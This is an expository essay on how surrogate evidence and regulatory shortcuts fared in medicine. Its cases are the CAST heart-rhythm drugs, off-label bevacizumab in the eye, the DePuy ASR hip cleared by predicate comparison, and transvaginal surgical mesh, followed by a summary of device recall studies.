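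In the placebo group, only 2.2% of patients died of a disturbed heart rhythm in ten months, so a drug that prevented every such death and had no other effect could have saved about two patients in a hundred. A drug that added a greater risk of death than that would cause more deaths than it prevented. The usual explanation for the added risk is that sodium-channel blockers slow the heart's electrical signal, and in scarred or blood-starved muscle a slowed signal can circle back and set off the rhythms the drugs were meant to prevent.

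The FDA restricted both drugs to life-threatening arrhythmias, and encainide's maker later withdrew it. Flecainide is still used, mostly to treat atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers) in people without heart damage.

According to *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, practice guidelines later extended the ban to a related drug, propafenone, and to thickened or diseased heart muscle of every kind, though CAST had studied only heart attack survivors. Few of those survivors had had the procedures now used to restore blood flow; 19% had had angioplasty and another 19% bypass surgery. Critics are right that this broad ban goes beyond what the trial tested. But their case is weaker than it would have been in the 1980s, because CAST has since established the danger in one group, though it remains unmeasured in the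 others. The ban also moved some patients to drugs with serious side effects of their own.

### A cancer drug in the eye

In wet age-related macular degeneration, fragile new blood vessels grow beneath the retina, leak fluid and destroy central vision. A protein called vascular endothelial growth factor (VEGF) drives their growth. Tumours also need new vessels, so Genentech developed bevacizumab (Avastin), an antibody that blocks VEGF, as a cancer treatment. The FDA approved it for advanced bowel cancer in 2004. By then Genentech was testing ranibizumab (Lucentis), a smaller relative of bevacizumab, in the eye.

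Ranibizumab gave strong evidence that blocking VEGF could save sight. *Development of Anti-VEGF Therapies for Intraocular Use* describes a trial in which 33.8% of patients on the standard dose could read at least 15 more letters on an eye chart after a year, compared with 5.0% of those given sham injections. Average vision rose by 7.2 letters with the drug and fell by 10.4 letters without it. In 2005, when such results were known but the FDA had not yet approved ranibizumab, eye doctors began injecting bevacizumab instead.

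*Anti-vascular endothelial growth factor in ophthalmology* summarises an early series by Avery and colleagues, who used bevacizumab to treat 81 eyes in 79 patients. After four weeks, the swelling and fluid had completely gone in 30 eyes, and average vision had improved from 20/200 to 20/125. The series had no control group, but patients with this disease rarely recover on their own.

Genentech had little reason to seek approval for bevacizumab in the eye. It already sold ranibizumab for about $2,000 a dose, while an eye dose of bevacizumab cost about $50. A successful trial would have helped doctors replace the company's expensive product with its cheap one. In 2007 Genentech moved to stop supplying bevacizumab to the pharmacies that divided it into eye doses, though it later agreed that doctors could buy the drug and have it sent to those pharmacies.

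### What CATT and IVAN found

The US National Eye Institute paid for the comparison that Genentech would not run. In the Comparison of Age-Related Macular Degeneration Treatments Trials (CATT), Martin, Maguire and colleagues (2011) randomised 1,208 patients at 44 centres to one of the two drugs, given either every month or only when the disease was active. They later excluded the 23 patients at one centre because the centre had seriously violated the protocol. Two treatments counted as equivalent if the confidence interval for the difference in vision lay within five letters, or one line of the chart, in either direction. Because the four groups formed six pairs, the investigators divided the usual 5% error rate by six and used 99.2% intervals.

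| Treatment | Letters gained after one year | Average injections | Drug cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranibizumab monthly | 8.5 | 11.7 | $23,400 |
| Bevacizumab monthly | 8.0 | 11.9 | $595 |
| Ranibizumab as needed | 6.8 | 6.9 | $13,800 |
| Bevacizumab as needed | 5.9 | 7.7 | $385 |

Bevacizumab and ranibizumab were equivalent when given on the same schedule. The results were inconclusive on whether bevacizumab given as needed was as good as either drug given monthly. *Ranibizumab and Bevacizumab for Treatment of Neovascular Age-related Macular Degeneration* (Martin, Maguire and colleagues, 2012) reported that after two years, patients on bevacizumab had gained an average of 1.4 fewer letters on an eye chart than patients on ranibizumab (95% interval 3.7 fewer to 0.8 more), a difference too small for most patients to notice.

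IVAN, a publicly funded British trial of 610 patients, found a similar result with less certainty. After one year, bevacizumab was about two letters behind ranibizumab, which was inconclusive under IVAN's stricter limit of 3.5 letters. After two years, it was 1.4 letters behind. *Bevacizumab and ranibizumab for neovascular age-related macular degeneration* pooled five trials with 2,686 patients and estimated a one-year difference of 0.57 letters.

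The evidence on harm is less settled. In the first year of CATT, 24.1% of patients on bevacizumab had a serious illness outside the eye, usually one that put them in hospital, compared with 19.0% on ranibizumab. After two years the figures were 39.9% and 31.7%. Deaths, strokes and heart attacks were about equally common with both drugs.

A difference of eight percentage points would matter a lot if bevacizumab caused it, but there are several reasons to doubt that it did. The dose in the eye is about one five-hundredth of the dose for cancer. Most of the additional illnesses were not of the kinds that VEGF-blocking drugs cause in cancer patients, and serious illness was more common in patients who had fewer injections. However, IVAN's blood tests showed that bevacizumab lowered VEGF in the bloodstream more than ranibizumab did, so a true difference is possible. In the five pooled trials,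 the odds of a serious illness were 34% higher on bevacizumab. A 2014 Cochrane review of nine trials and 3,665 patients found only an 8% higher risk, with an interval from 10% lower to 31% higher.

### The syringe as well as the drug

CATT tested bevacizumab in better conditions than many patients get. A sterile facility repackaged the trial's drug into glass vials. In ordinary practice, compounding pharmacies divide a vial meant for one cancer patient into many small syringes, and a mistake in that step can infect many eyes. In 2011, several patients in Florida lost their sight in an outbreak traced to syringes from one pharmacy.

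Al-khersan, Busquets and colleagues (2025), in *Supply Chain Volatility of Repackaged Intravitreal Bevacizumab*, list other problems, including silicone oil in the syringes and protein concentrations that vary even within one pharmacy's output. A recall in October 2023 affected about 370,000 units. A year later Pine Pharmaceuticals, one of the largest US suppliers, announced that it would stop making the syringes. Al-khersan and colleagues then surveyed American retina specialists, and two-thirds of the 287 who replied had had trouble getting the drug in the previous year. Only 15% of those contacted replied, and worried specialists were probably more likely to reply.

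Some insurers have pressed doctors to extend the inference to biosimilars, near-copies of bevacizumab that other companies make for cancer. The American Academy of Ophthalmology, in *Insurance Companies Are Pushing Biosimilar Drugs*, objected that nobody had tested them in the eye. One, Pfizer's Zirabev, contains a buffering agent that is toxic to cells on the eye's surface and whose effect on the retina is unknown. CATT provides evidence about the active antibody, but little about an ingredient that was not in the trial's vials.

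The FDA did not approve a version of bevacizumab made for the eye until 2026. Outlook Therapeutics had won authorisation for its version, Lytenava, in the European Union and Britain in 2024. The FDA turned it down three times, according to Optometry Times' *FDA approves Outlook Therapeutics' Lytenava for wet AMD* (2026), first citing manufacturing problems and weak evidence, and then the lack of confirmatory evidence that it worked. Despite CATT, the company still had to show that its own product worked.

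Outlook appealed and won. Retinal Physician's *Outlook Wins FDA Appeal for Ophthalmic Bevacizumab* reports that the agency's senior drug reviewers relied on one main trial, and accepted a second trial, the known course of the untreated disease and evidence on the drug's mechanism as supporting evidence. The FDA approved Lytenava on 24 July 2026, and the company planned to launch it in the United States by the end of the year. It expects 12 years of exclusivity, according to Big Molecule Watch's *Outlook Therapeutics Secures FDA Approval for LYTENAVA* (2026). Off-label bevacizumab is still the main competitor, with about 2.7 million US injections a year, according to a company figure reported by Myshko (2026).

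CATT enrolled people whose eyes had never been treated, so its result does not show that someone doing well on another drug can safely switch to bevacizumab. Weiner and Stonehill (2026), in *Switch to off-label bevacizumab may be detrimental to patients with wet AMD*, report worse outcomes in patients who switched from approved drugs to bevacizumab for financial reasons. The study looked back at records from a single centre, so other changes in those patients' care or finances may explain the result.

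### Why one inference held and the other failed

In both cases doctors had a plausible mechanism for the drug and could see its effect, as extra beats disappeared from a heart tracing or fluid drained from a retina. The cases differed in how many of the steps between giving the drug and benefiting the patient had already been tested.

Randomised trials of ranibizumab had already tested nearly all of the reasoning for using bevacizumab in the eye. They had shown that blocking VEGF in this disease improved sight itself, so doctors had only to assume that a closely related antibody would do the same. Nobody had shown that suppressing extra heartbeats with any drug prolonged life. Doctors also had a better chance of catching an error in the eye, because they tested each patient's sight every few weeks and knew how quickly it declined without treatment, whereas patients killed by a heart drug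 had seemed well until the day they died.

Retinal fluid was also a surrogate, and an imperfect one. After a year of monthly injections, scans showed no fluid in 43.7% of CATT patients on ranibizumab and 26.0% of those on bevacizumab, yet the two groups' vision was almost the same. Anyone who chose ranibizumab because of the scans would have paid forty times as much for no measurable gain in vision over that year.

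Doctors had reason to doubt the heart drugs before CAST. Safety data from 1980 to 1985 had linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with existing heart disease, and this was part of the reason for running the trial. In 1980 British researchers had also tested a related drug, lorcainide, in fewer than a hundred heart attack patients, and far more died on the drug than on placebo. They attributed the difference to chance and did not publish it until 1993. Together these signs justified a trial before wide use, though they could not have shown that the drugs would more than double the death rate. A well-informed doctor in 2006 could reasonably have predicted bevacizumab's benefit to sight, but nobody could have ruled out a modest rise in serious illness, and trials with thousands of patients have still not done so.

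Bevacizumab has also failed in a use that the FDA had approved. In 2008 the agency provisionally approved it for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth, a surrogate for longer survival. Later trials found a smaller delay and no gain in survival, and the FDA withdrew the indication in 2011. The drug's good record in one disease and its well-understood mechanism were not enough to show that it would help patients with another.

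### How off-label uses fare in head-to-head trials

Two cases cannot show which outcome is more common. The best systematic evidence is *Off-label treatments were not consistently better or worse than approved drug treatments* (Ladanie, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2018), which draws on systematic reviews of randomised trials that compared an off-label drug directly with an approved one, for any disease and any medical outcome. It includes 25 such comparisons, covering 153 trials and 24,592 patients. The off-label drug was significantly better in five comparisons, significantly worse in one, and not significantly different in the other 19. In a small set of trials, the lack of a significant difference can mean either that the drugs are equally good or that the trials had too few patients to tell.

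This challenges the assumption that an approved drug must be the better choice, and bevacizumab fits the pattern. But the sample leaves out most off-label prescribing. Researchers tend to run head-to-head trials on uses that already look promising, and reviewers can pool only existing trials. Uses with no approved drug cannot be included at all. CAST would not have qualified, because it compared its drugs with placebo. Many current uses of bevacizumab would not qualify either. In Al-khersan and colleagues' survey, 85% of retina specialists said they give it to at least some patients whose condition has no approved drug.

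Studies that follow a drug through its later research give a less favourable picture. *Diminishing clinical impact for post-approval cancer clinical trials* traced the origins of further approvals for cancer drugs. In one analysis of 30 such approvals, only 23% came from research begun after the drug's first approval, and the rest came from programmes already under way. McGill University's *Concerns raised about efficacy of off-label use of already approved drugs* describes a reconstruction of the published trials of pregabalin, a close relative of gabapentin. The researchers concluded that work done after the first approval was often better at suggesting that the drug might help in other diseases than at establishing that it did.

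## The DePuy metal-on-metal hip

In 2005, DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, brought a new artificial hip, the ASR XL, to the US market through 510(k) clearance, without a clinical trial. Surgeons in England and Wales had to replace about 13% of these hips within five years, more than four times the rate for artificial hips in general.

### One cup, two routes to market

In a conventional artificial hip, a metal ball on a stem in the thigh bone turns in a plastic cup fixed to the pelvis. The plastic slowly wears away, so younger and more active patients often need a second operation. *Out of joint* (Cohen, 2011), an investigation for the medical journal *BMJ*, explains that a metal cup looked better because manufacturers could make metal surfaces so smooth that they would trap a film of fluid between them and, in perfect conditions, never touch.

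DePuy designed a shallow one-piece cup of cobalt-chromium alloy and used it in two products. One was for hip resurfacing, in which the surgeon keeps the top of the thigh bone and caps it with metal. The other, the ASR XL, was for total hip replacement, in which the surgeon cuts off the top of the bone and fits a large metal ball on a stem. Both products went on sale in 2003 in Europe, where the rules did not require tests in patients.

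The FDA treated resurfacing as a new technique, so DePuy had to seek premarket approval and run a clinical study. French health officials reviewed the study in 2008 and found that 4.9% of the ASR patients had broken the neck of the thigh bone within two years. Experienced surgeons expect no more than 1% a year. *Hip Device Phaseout Followed F.D.A. Data Request* (Meier, 2012) describes a confidential letter from August 2009 in which the FDA turned down the resurfacing version. The agency found the data inadequate and called the metal levels in some patients' blood "concerning".

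By then American surgeons had been implanting the same cup for four years as part of the ASR XL. Metal-on-metal total hips were on sale before 1976 and were among the class III devices that could still be cleared through 510(k). The FDA took 514 days to grant the first clearance, according to Innolitics, so the review was more than a formality.

### Ninety-five ancestors

Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, used FDA documents to trace the ASR XL's predicates back more than five decades and found 95 devices, including 52 cups and 15 balls and sleeves. They date the clearance to July 2008, but that submission only added larger sizes. The original clearance appears in DePuy's *510(k) Summary* (2005), and the later steps appear in Innolitics' *DEPUY ASR 300 ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* and *DEPUY ASR XL MODULAR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM*.

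| Date of clearance | What it covered | Earlier devices that DePuy cited |
|---|---|---|
| August 2005 | Cups of 44–62 mm, balls of 39–55 mm | Pinnacle metal-on-metal cup; Wright Medical's Transcend metal hip; Ultima balls and adapter sleeves |
| January 2008 | ASR 300 cup | The 2005 ASR cup; Pinnacle cup; Lunceford porous-coated cup (1982) |
| July 2008 | Cups of 64–70 mm, balls of 57–63 mm | Both ASR cups; Transcend in larger sizes; two sets of adapter sleeves; two stems |

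The Pinnacle and Transcend hips were the precedent for metal turning on metal. The Ultima sleeves provided a way to fit a large ball on an ordinary stem. They came from a system of "unipolar" balls, which surgeons usually use when they replace only the ball, so that the new ball moves against the patient's own cartilage. Porous coatings, which let bone grow into the cup, dated back at least to the Lunceford cup.

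Ardaugh and colleagues argue that the FDA accepted the coating, the metal bearing and the large ball by comparison with different predicates, though no earlier device had combined all three. They call this a split predicate. The FDA forbids split predicates, but it uses the term only for combinations of devices with different intended uses, and it allows a company to combine features from several predicates that share an intended use. According to Lefkovich and Rothenberg, most academics accept that comparison with a single predicate gives good assurance in most cases, but many doubt that comparison with several can do the same.

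The chain ended in three hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) quotes the three researchers as saying that surgeons had dropped all of them long before because they failed much more often than other hips. Some long-term studies, however, found that the McKee-Farrar lasted about as well as the plastic-cup hips of its day. But even a perfect match with these three hips would have shown only that the ASR XL was as good as hips that surgeons had stopped using.

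### Why two safe hips do not vouch for a third

Suppose that surgeons must replace 3% of ordinary hips within five years. Hip A has a metal bearing and a small ball, hip B has a plastic bearing and a large ball, and 4% of each fail. Most surgeons would call both safe. A company now makes hip C, with a metal bearing and a large ball. Its failure rate is

3% + 1% + 1% + x,

where x is the effect of having both features together. If x is zero, 5% of these hips fail. If x is eight percentage points, 13% fail. Patients with hip A show what the metal bearing costs and patients with hip B show what the large ball costs, but nobody in either group had both, so a million more of them would reveal nothing about x. A device with three borrowed features has four such unknowns, one for each pair of features and one for all three together.

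Engineers can sometimes justify setting x to zero. For example, a new coating on the outside of a cup probably has no effect on how the ball turns inside it. Setting x to zero is harder to justify for ball size and bearing material, because both affect the same moving surface. RAPS reports a study of British registry data in which the failure rate of metal-on-metal hips with stems rose by 2% for each extra millimetre of ball diameter. In the same study, larger balls lasted longer than smaller ones when both surfaces were ceramic.

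### How the cup shed metal

The fluid film protects the metal only if the ball presses well inside the cup. The ASR cup was shallower than a half-sphere, which allowed more movement and spared some bone but brought the rim closer to the point of greatest load. A cup that spans 160 degrees instead of a half-sphere's 180 has its upper rim as close to the load as a half-sphere set 10 degrees too steep. When the ball pressed on the rim, the film broke down and metal scraped metal.

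In a 2005 debate, Derek McMinn, who designed the rival Birmingham resurfacing hip, criticised the ASR's shallow cup and the rim inside it. He predicted more wear and less tolerance of imperfect surgery. He had a commercial interest, but later evidence supports him. FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* summarises tests on more than 2,000 total hips from several manufacturers that had failed and been removed. Wear and blood metal levels tended to be higher with loading at the rim, larger balls and cups that covered less of the ball. Wear at the joint between ball and stem was another factor. The ASR XL had that joint and the resurfacing version did not, which may be why the XL did slightly worse.

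Tony Nargol, a surgeon in the north of England, had taken part in DePuy's US study. In early 2007 some of his patients reported groin pain and trouble walking. When he operated again, he found that the muscle and soft tissue around the hip had been destroyed, and in some patients the bone too. Pus-like fluid came from the joint, but he found no infection. The cause was a reaction to metal debris. Cobalt and chromium also entered the blood, reaching 100 times normal levels in some patients. According to *Framing the failure of medical implants*, blood tests showed that a resurfaced hip could be failing in someone who felt no pain.

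Women did worst, probably because they usually received the smaller sizes. In 2007 a DePuy engineer presented two-year results in which 30% of women and 7.5% of men had markedly raised metal levels. The engineer blamed surgical technique, although the company's own design surgeons had done the operations.

### What the joint registries caught

A joint registry records the make of every implant and every revision (an operation to replace or remove an implant), so it can calculate a revision rate for each model. The Australian registry looks for models with twice the revision rate of others in their class. In 2007 it reported that 5.16% of ASR hips had needed revision within two years (95% interval 3.50% to 7.56%), compared with an expected rate of about 2%.

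Stephen Graves, the registry's director and one of the three researchers who traced the hip's ancestry, says the registry warned DePuy and the Australian regulator 17 times between 2007 and 2009. DePuy replied that surgeons were still learning the technique and were choosing unsuitable patients. But the registry found that surgeons who did many of the operations had the same failure rate as those who did few, which is hard to explain if inexperience was the cause.

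| Source | Device | Follow-up | Revised | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian registry, 2007 | ASR | 2 years | 5.2% | About 2% expected |
| Registry for England and Wales, 2010 | ASR resurfacing | 5 years | 12% | About 3% for all hips |
| Registry for England and Wales, 2010 | ASR XL | 5 years | 13% | About 3% for all hips |
| British Orthopaedic Association, 2011 | ASR XL | 6 years | Up to 49% | 12–15% at 5 years for some other large metal hips, counting revisions still to come |

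The 49% is the top of a range, not a national average. Surgeons also revise a hip more readily once they know it is faulty, so post-recall revision rates partly reflect the recall itself.

Figures published in 2020 by the Australian registry (AOANJRR) come close to testing the FDA's 2005 finding of equivalence. They cover hips that used the same stem, DePuy's Corail, with different cups. Surgeons had revised 1,320 of 2,901 hips with the ASR cup (46%). They had revised 121 of 966 hips with the metal-on-metal version of the Pinnacle cup (13%), which DePuy had named as a predicate. They had revised 1,771 of 51,688 hips with other Pinnacle cups (3%), though many of those hips were newer and had had less time to fail.

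The British regulator told Cohen that studies before approval may be too small and short to find such problems. A rough calculation partly supports this. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need about 540 patients in each group at the two-year rates of 5.2% and 2%, but only about 110 at the five-year rates of 13% and 3%. A trial of ordinary size could have caught the fault if DePuy had waited for the five-year results. The smaller resurfacing study had shown warning signs within two years.

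Registries reveal a fault only after surgeons have put the device into many patients, and they miss damage that has not yet led to an operation. Still, Australia's registry found the problem first, although Australia, according to *What is happening with hip replacement?*, did not require clinical evidence for a new hip either. The United States had no national joint registry at the time.

### Recall and settlement

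In September 2009, weeks after the FDA's refusal letter, DePuy's executives decided to phase out both versions while selling the remaining stock. The company withdrew the ASR in Australia at the end of that year and recalled it worldwide in August 2010. About 93,000 patients had received one, roughly a third of them in the United States. DePuy said its own data showed the hip performing as well as competing hips, and that it had planned the phase-out because sales were falling. The FDA's recall record, *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011), lists device design as the cause.

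In November 2013 Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle some 8,000 American claims, at roughly $300,000 each, from patients who had already had the hip removed.

### Why the comparison seemed adequate

DePuy based its 2005 claim on similarities in design, materials and intended use. In 2008 it told the FDA that it was only adding cup sizes and that the change raised no new issues of safety or effectiveness. The company had also tested the hip on machines that imitate walking, as European standards required.

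This reasoning fits the FDA's sequence of decisions. Shallower and deeper metal cups raise the same question of how fast the metal wears, so reviewers could accept laboratory evidence in place of a trial. That evidence was the weak point. The FDA now says the failed metal hips wore more than the tests in their makers' submissions had predicted, and it has helped develop harsher tests.

Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the agency's device centre, said in 2012 that the law required the agency to accept any eligible predicate unless it or a court had ordered that device off the market. Because DePuy recalled the ASR XL voluntarily, another company could have cited it as a predicate.

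But the FDA could have closed the route itself. In 1990 Congress had told it to set a schedule for moving its remaining class III devices to premarket approval. In August 2001 an expert panel advised keeping metal-on-metal hips in class III, because too little was known to write special controls for them. The FDA cleared the ASR XL four years later and did not close the route until 2016.

Premarket approval would not have guaranteed a good hip. The FDA gave premarket approval to the Birmingham resurfacing device in 2006, relying mainly on data from patients treated by its inventor, McMinn. In 2015 the device's maker withdrew the smaller sizes and advised against using it in women, because too many had failed. In UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), Rita Redberg, the senior author of the ancestry study, notes that premarket approval does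 not always involve a randomised trial, and she wants one for every high-risk device.

### What the FDA required afterwards

In May 2011 the FDA ordered all five companies then selling metal-on-metal total hips in the United States to study their patients' blood and health and to examine failed implants. The agency can order such studies for any device meant to stay in the body for more than a year if its failure could cause serious harm (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, 2012), so it could have ordered one for the ASR XL in 2005.

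The studies cast doubt on a blood test that doctors had been using to find failing hips. The recall notice had advised closer checks on patients with more than 7 parts per billion of cobalt or chromium in their blood, but some patients above that level had no symptoms, and others below it had been harmed.

In June 2012, an expert panel advised against using metal-on-metal hips (Gaffney, *FDA Meeting on Hip Implants Recommends Against Use*, 2012). FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016) gave manufacturers until 18 May 2016 to apply for premarket approval or stop selling them. No metal-on-metal total hip now has that approval in the United States, though two resurfacing devices do.

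## Surgical mesh and the record of devices cleared by comparison

DePuy redesigned an artificial hip for the same use. Makers of surgical mesh, a sheet of plastic fibre that surgeons implant to strengthen weak tissue, instead kept the product broadly similar but sold it for use in new parts of the body. Surgeons first used mesh to repair hernias, then to treat urinary incontinence, and then to treat prolapse, in which pelvic organs sag into the vagina. The FDA cleared each new use by comparison with earlier mesh. In 2019 it ordered companies to stop selling mesh for vaginal repair of prolapse, because they had not shown that its benefits outweighed its risks.

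### From the abdominal wall to the pelvic floor

*Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, by Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues, reports that surgeons have patched hernias with Mersilene, Ethicon's polyester mesh, since 1954. The mesh was on sale before the 1976 law, and the FDA had never reviewed evidence that it was safe.

In November 1996 the FDA cleared Boston Scientific's ProteGen sling for stress incontinence, in which women leak urine when they cough, laugh or lift. The surgeon passes a strip of fabric under the urethra to support it. ProteGen's predicate was Mersilene, which nobody had tested in the pelvic floor, according to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) found that the public summary of the clearance mentions bench tests without giving details and contains no clinical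 data.

Boston Scientific recalled its ProteGen sling in January 1999, after the fabric had worn through the vaginal wall in many patients. *Global Convergence on the Bioethics of Surgical Implants* puts such erosions at 10% of cases. A year before the recall, the FDA had cleared Ethicon's tension-free vaginal tape (TVT) by comparison with ProteGen, and other companies later cited TVT to support their own clearances. Heneghan and colleagues found 22 clearances linked directly to ProteGen. TVT, a loosely knitted polypropylene tape, proved much better than ProteGen. In *Transvaginal mesh failure* (2017), Heneghan, Aronson and colleagues call the evidence on bladder slings "to some extent reassuring".

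The next step was pelvic organ prolapse, in which the bladder, bowel or uterus drops against the vaginal wall. About half of women who have given birth have it, and about 11% of those need surgery, according to *Management of Mesh Complications after SUI and POP Repair*. Surgeons traditionally stitched the woman's own tissue, but the prolapse came back in up to 30% of patients, and mesh was meant to make the repair firmer. Surgeons had used mesh in abdominal operations for prolapse since the 1970s and had been placing it through the vagina for several years before the FDA cleared the first mesh made specifically for prolapse in 2001, according to *The Role of Vaginal Mesh Procedures in Pelvic Organ Prolapse Surgery*. About 100 products followed.

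| Use | Where the mesh sits | Load | Typical patients | Evidence at clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernia | Patch in the abdominal wall, usually placed through sterilised skin | Pressure inside the abdomen | Men and women of all ages | Sale before 1976, with no FDA review |
| Stress incontinence | Narrow strip under the urethra, placed through the vagina | Brief pressure from coughing or straining | Women, often after childbirth | For ProteGen, bench tests with no published details |
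| Prolapse | Large sheet just beneath the thin vaginal wall | Constant weight of the organs, plus stretching during movement and sex | Mostly women past menopause | Laboratory or animal tests, no clinical trials |

These differences did not block clearance, because the FDA defines the purpose of surgical mesh as reinforcing weak tissue, and all three uses fit that description. The agency's 1999 guidance asked companies for a mesh's tensile and burst strength but not for tests of repeated loading, and researchers at the time knew little about the forces in the pelvic floor. A burst test measures how hard it is to tear a mesh, but most of the injuries to women happened when the mesh eroded through the vaginal wall, caused infection, or shrank and pulled painfully on the tissue around it.

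### Trials that came after the sales

Heneghan and colleagues traced 61 mesh devices back to Mersilene and ProteGen and found no clinical trial evidence in any of the submissions. For the 29 products whose dates they could establish, the first randomised trial was published a median of five years after clearance (range one to 14 years). Some of those trials must have begun earlier, since publication takes time, but none was available to FDA reviewers.

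The one-year lag for Ethicon's Prolift is misleading because it is counted from the FDA's clearance in 2008. Ethicon's parent company, Johnson & Johnson, had been selling Prolift since 2005, having decided that it was similar enough to an earlier mesh to need no new submission. Counted from the first sale, the lag was about four years.

Ethicon also used TVT's good record to sell a different operation. In 2006 it introduced TVT Secur, a shorter sling that the surgeon inserts through a single cut and anchors with new tips. Regulators in the United States, Europe and Canada accepted evidence from the original tape, and the company added unpublished animal tests of how firmly the tips held, according to *Single incision device (TVT Secur) versus retropubic tension-free vaginal tape device (TVT)*. In 2007, a group of surgeons worried by the lack of clinical evidence decided to run their own trial.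 By the time a Cochrane review concluded that TVT Secur was worse than standard slings, Ethicon had stopped selling it.

Mesh repaired prolapse as its makers said it would, and surgeons who tracked only whether the prolapse came back would have judged it the better operation. *Surgical Updates in the Treatment of Pelvic Organ Prolapse* describes a trial by Altman and colleagues, who randomised 389 women to mesh or to standard repair of the front vaginal wall. After a year, 61% of the mesh group and 35% of the standard group had a successful repair, judged by both anatomy and symptoms. The mesh group also had more bladder perforations and bleeding. A 2016 Cochrane review found that women with mesh had fewer repeat operations for prolapse, but were 2.4 times as likely to need another operation for prolapse, incontinence or exposed mesh. About 8% of women with mesh had surgery because it had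 become exposed.

Altman's trial and others like it measured success at one year in women who would have the implant for life. The final report of PROSPECT, a large British trial that the Scottish Government's *Transvaginal mesh implants independent review* considered, appeared in 2016. Women who had mesh in a first prolapse operation were no better off after two years than women who had standard repair, and more than one in ten had a mesh complication.

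### From a warning to a ban on sales

The FDA first warned doctors about vaginal mesh in October 2008, after receiving more than 1,000 reports of serious side effects. In July 2011 it said that serious complications were not rare and that mesh had not been shown to improve symptoms or quality of life more than conventional surgery. *The international discussion and the new regulations concerning transvaginal mesh implants* objects that the agency reviewed studies from 1996 to 2011 and that most of the meshes in them are no longer on sale.

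In January 2012 the FDA ordered manufacturers to study their products. By March 2017, according to Heneghan and colleagues, companies had responded to 79 of the 119 orders by no longer selling the device and to 26 by removing the prolapse indication. Only 11 orders had led to studies, and one of the seven studies was a randomised trial. Withdrawal protected future patients, but it ended research that could have shown women who already had these implants what to expect. By then, patients had filed more than 100,000 lawsuits.

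The FDA moved mesh for vaginal repair of prolapse into class III in January 2016. Boston Scientific and Coloplast, the last two sellers, applied for premarket approval. The agency's advisers thought mesh should outperform ordinary repair after three years to justify its additional risks, and neither company could show that it did. On 16 April 2019 the FDA ordered both to stop selling it. In 2022, after the companies' studies had reached three years, the FDA reported that mesh had performed about as well as ordinary repair but still carried the extra risk of erosion. The order does not cover hernia mesh, bladder slings or mesh implanted through the abdomen to treat prolapse.

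### Recalled meshes in the family tree

Zargar and Carr traced the predicates of all 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015 as far back as public records allowed, and found 771 links among 477 devices. Most of the new meshes cited a single predicate, but the median number of ancestors was 33, over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165.

The paper's abstract says that 97% of the devices descend from six meshes sold before 1976. That percentage seems to come from adding up the descendants of each of the six, which would count a device twice if it descended from two of them. The figure for recent products is more reliable. Of the 74 new meshes with a named predicate, 52 led back to a mesh from before 1976, and the other 22 could not be traced that far because paperwork was missing.

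Twelve of the 74 descended from at least one of three hernia meshes that manufacturers had recalled for flaws in design or materials, and five descended from all three. One of the three recalled meshes was the Composix Kugel patch, whose plastic ring could break inside the patient. The true number with a recalled ancestor is probably higher, because Zargar and Carr did not count ProteGen, which has 103 descendants in the same network, as recalled. They probably left it out because the FDA's online recall database begins in 2002.

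A device descended from a recalled one is not necessarily faulty, since the manufacturer can correct the flaw in its next model. In *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, Pai (2021) found that every machine then sold in the US for giving patients nitric oxide gas descended from one that its maker had recalled for a design flaw. He also found little similarity between the written descriptions of recalled insulin pumps and those of pumps on sale, but pumps with different descriptions can still share a defective part. Regulators can use ancestry to choose which products to check, but they still have to examine the products themselves.

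### The Institute of Medicine's verdict

In 2009 the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government on health, to review the 510(k) route. The institute's committee concluded in its 2011 report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, that clearance is generally not an evaluation of safety and effectiveness, because matching a product to a predicate that was never evaluated shows neither. The committee saw no way to fix this while substantial equivalence remained the legal test, so it recommended that the government design a replacement for the route, with closer monitoring of devices after they go on sale.

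The committee saw no sign of a public health crisis, but it said the available data were too poor to show how safe cleared devices were. The FDA refused to abandon the clearance route, and Congress has kept it.

### What recall studies found

Researchers have mostly used recalls to fill that gap in the data. The FDA numbers its recall classes in the opposite order from its device classes, so a class I recall is the most serious and covers products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

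Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) examined 113 recalls of the most serious kind from 2005 to 2009. According to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of their study and others, 80 of the devices (71%) had come through 510(k). That percentage is hard to interpret because Shapiro estimates that about 98% of devices needing premarket review take this route. Cleared devices therefore had fewer serious recalls than their share would predict. A more informative finding is that 13 of the 80 were high-risk class III devices, which Congress had meant to go through premarket approval.

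Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, used software to extract predicates from the public files of 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, companies had issued class I or II recalls for 4,007 of them (11.4%). Devices that cited more predicates had slightly more recalls. Devices citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than those whose predicates had none (95% interval 2.8 to 15.8), but only 0.8% of devices, about 280, were in that group. Even if those predicates caused the whole difference, banning them would have prevented recalls of about 26 devices, less than 1% of the 4,007.

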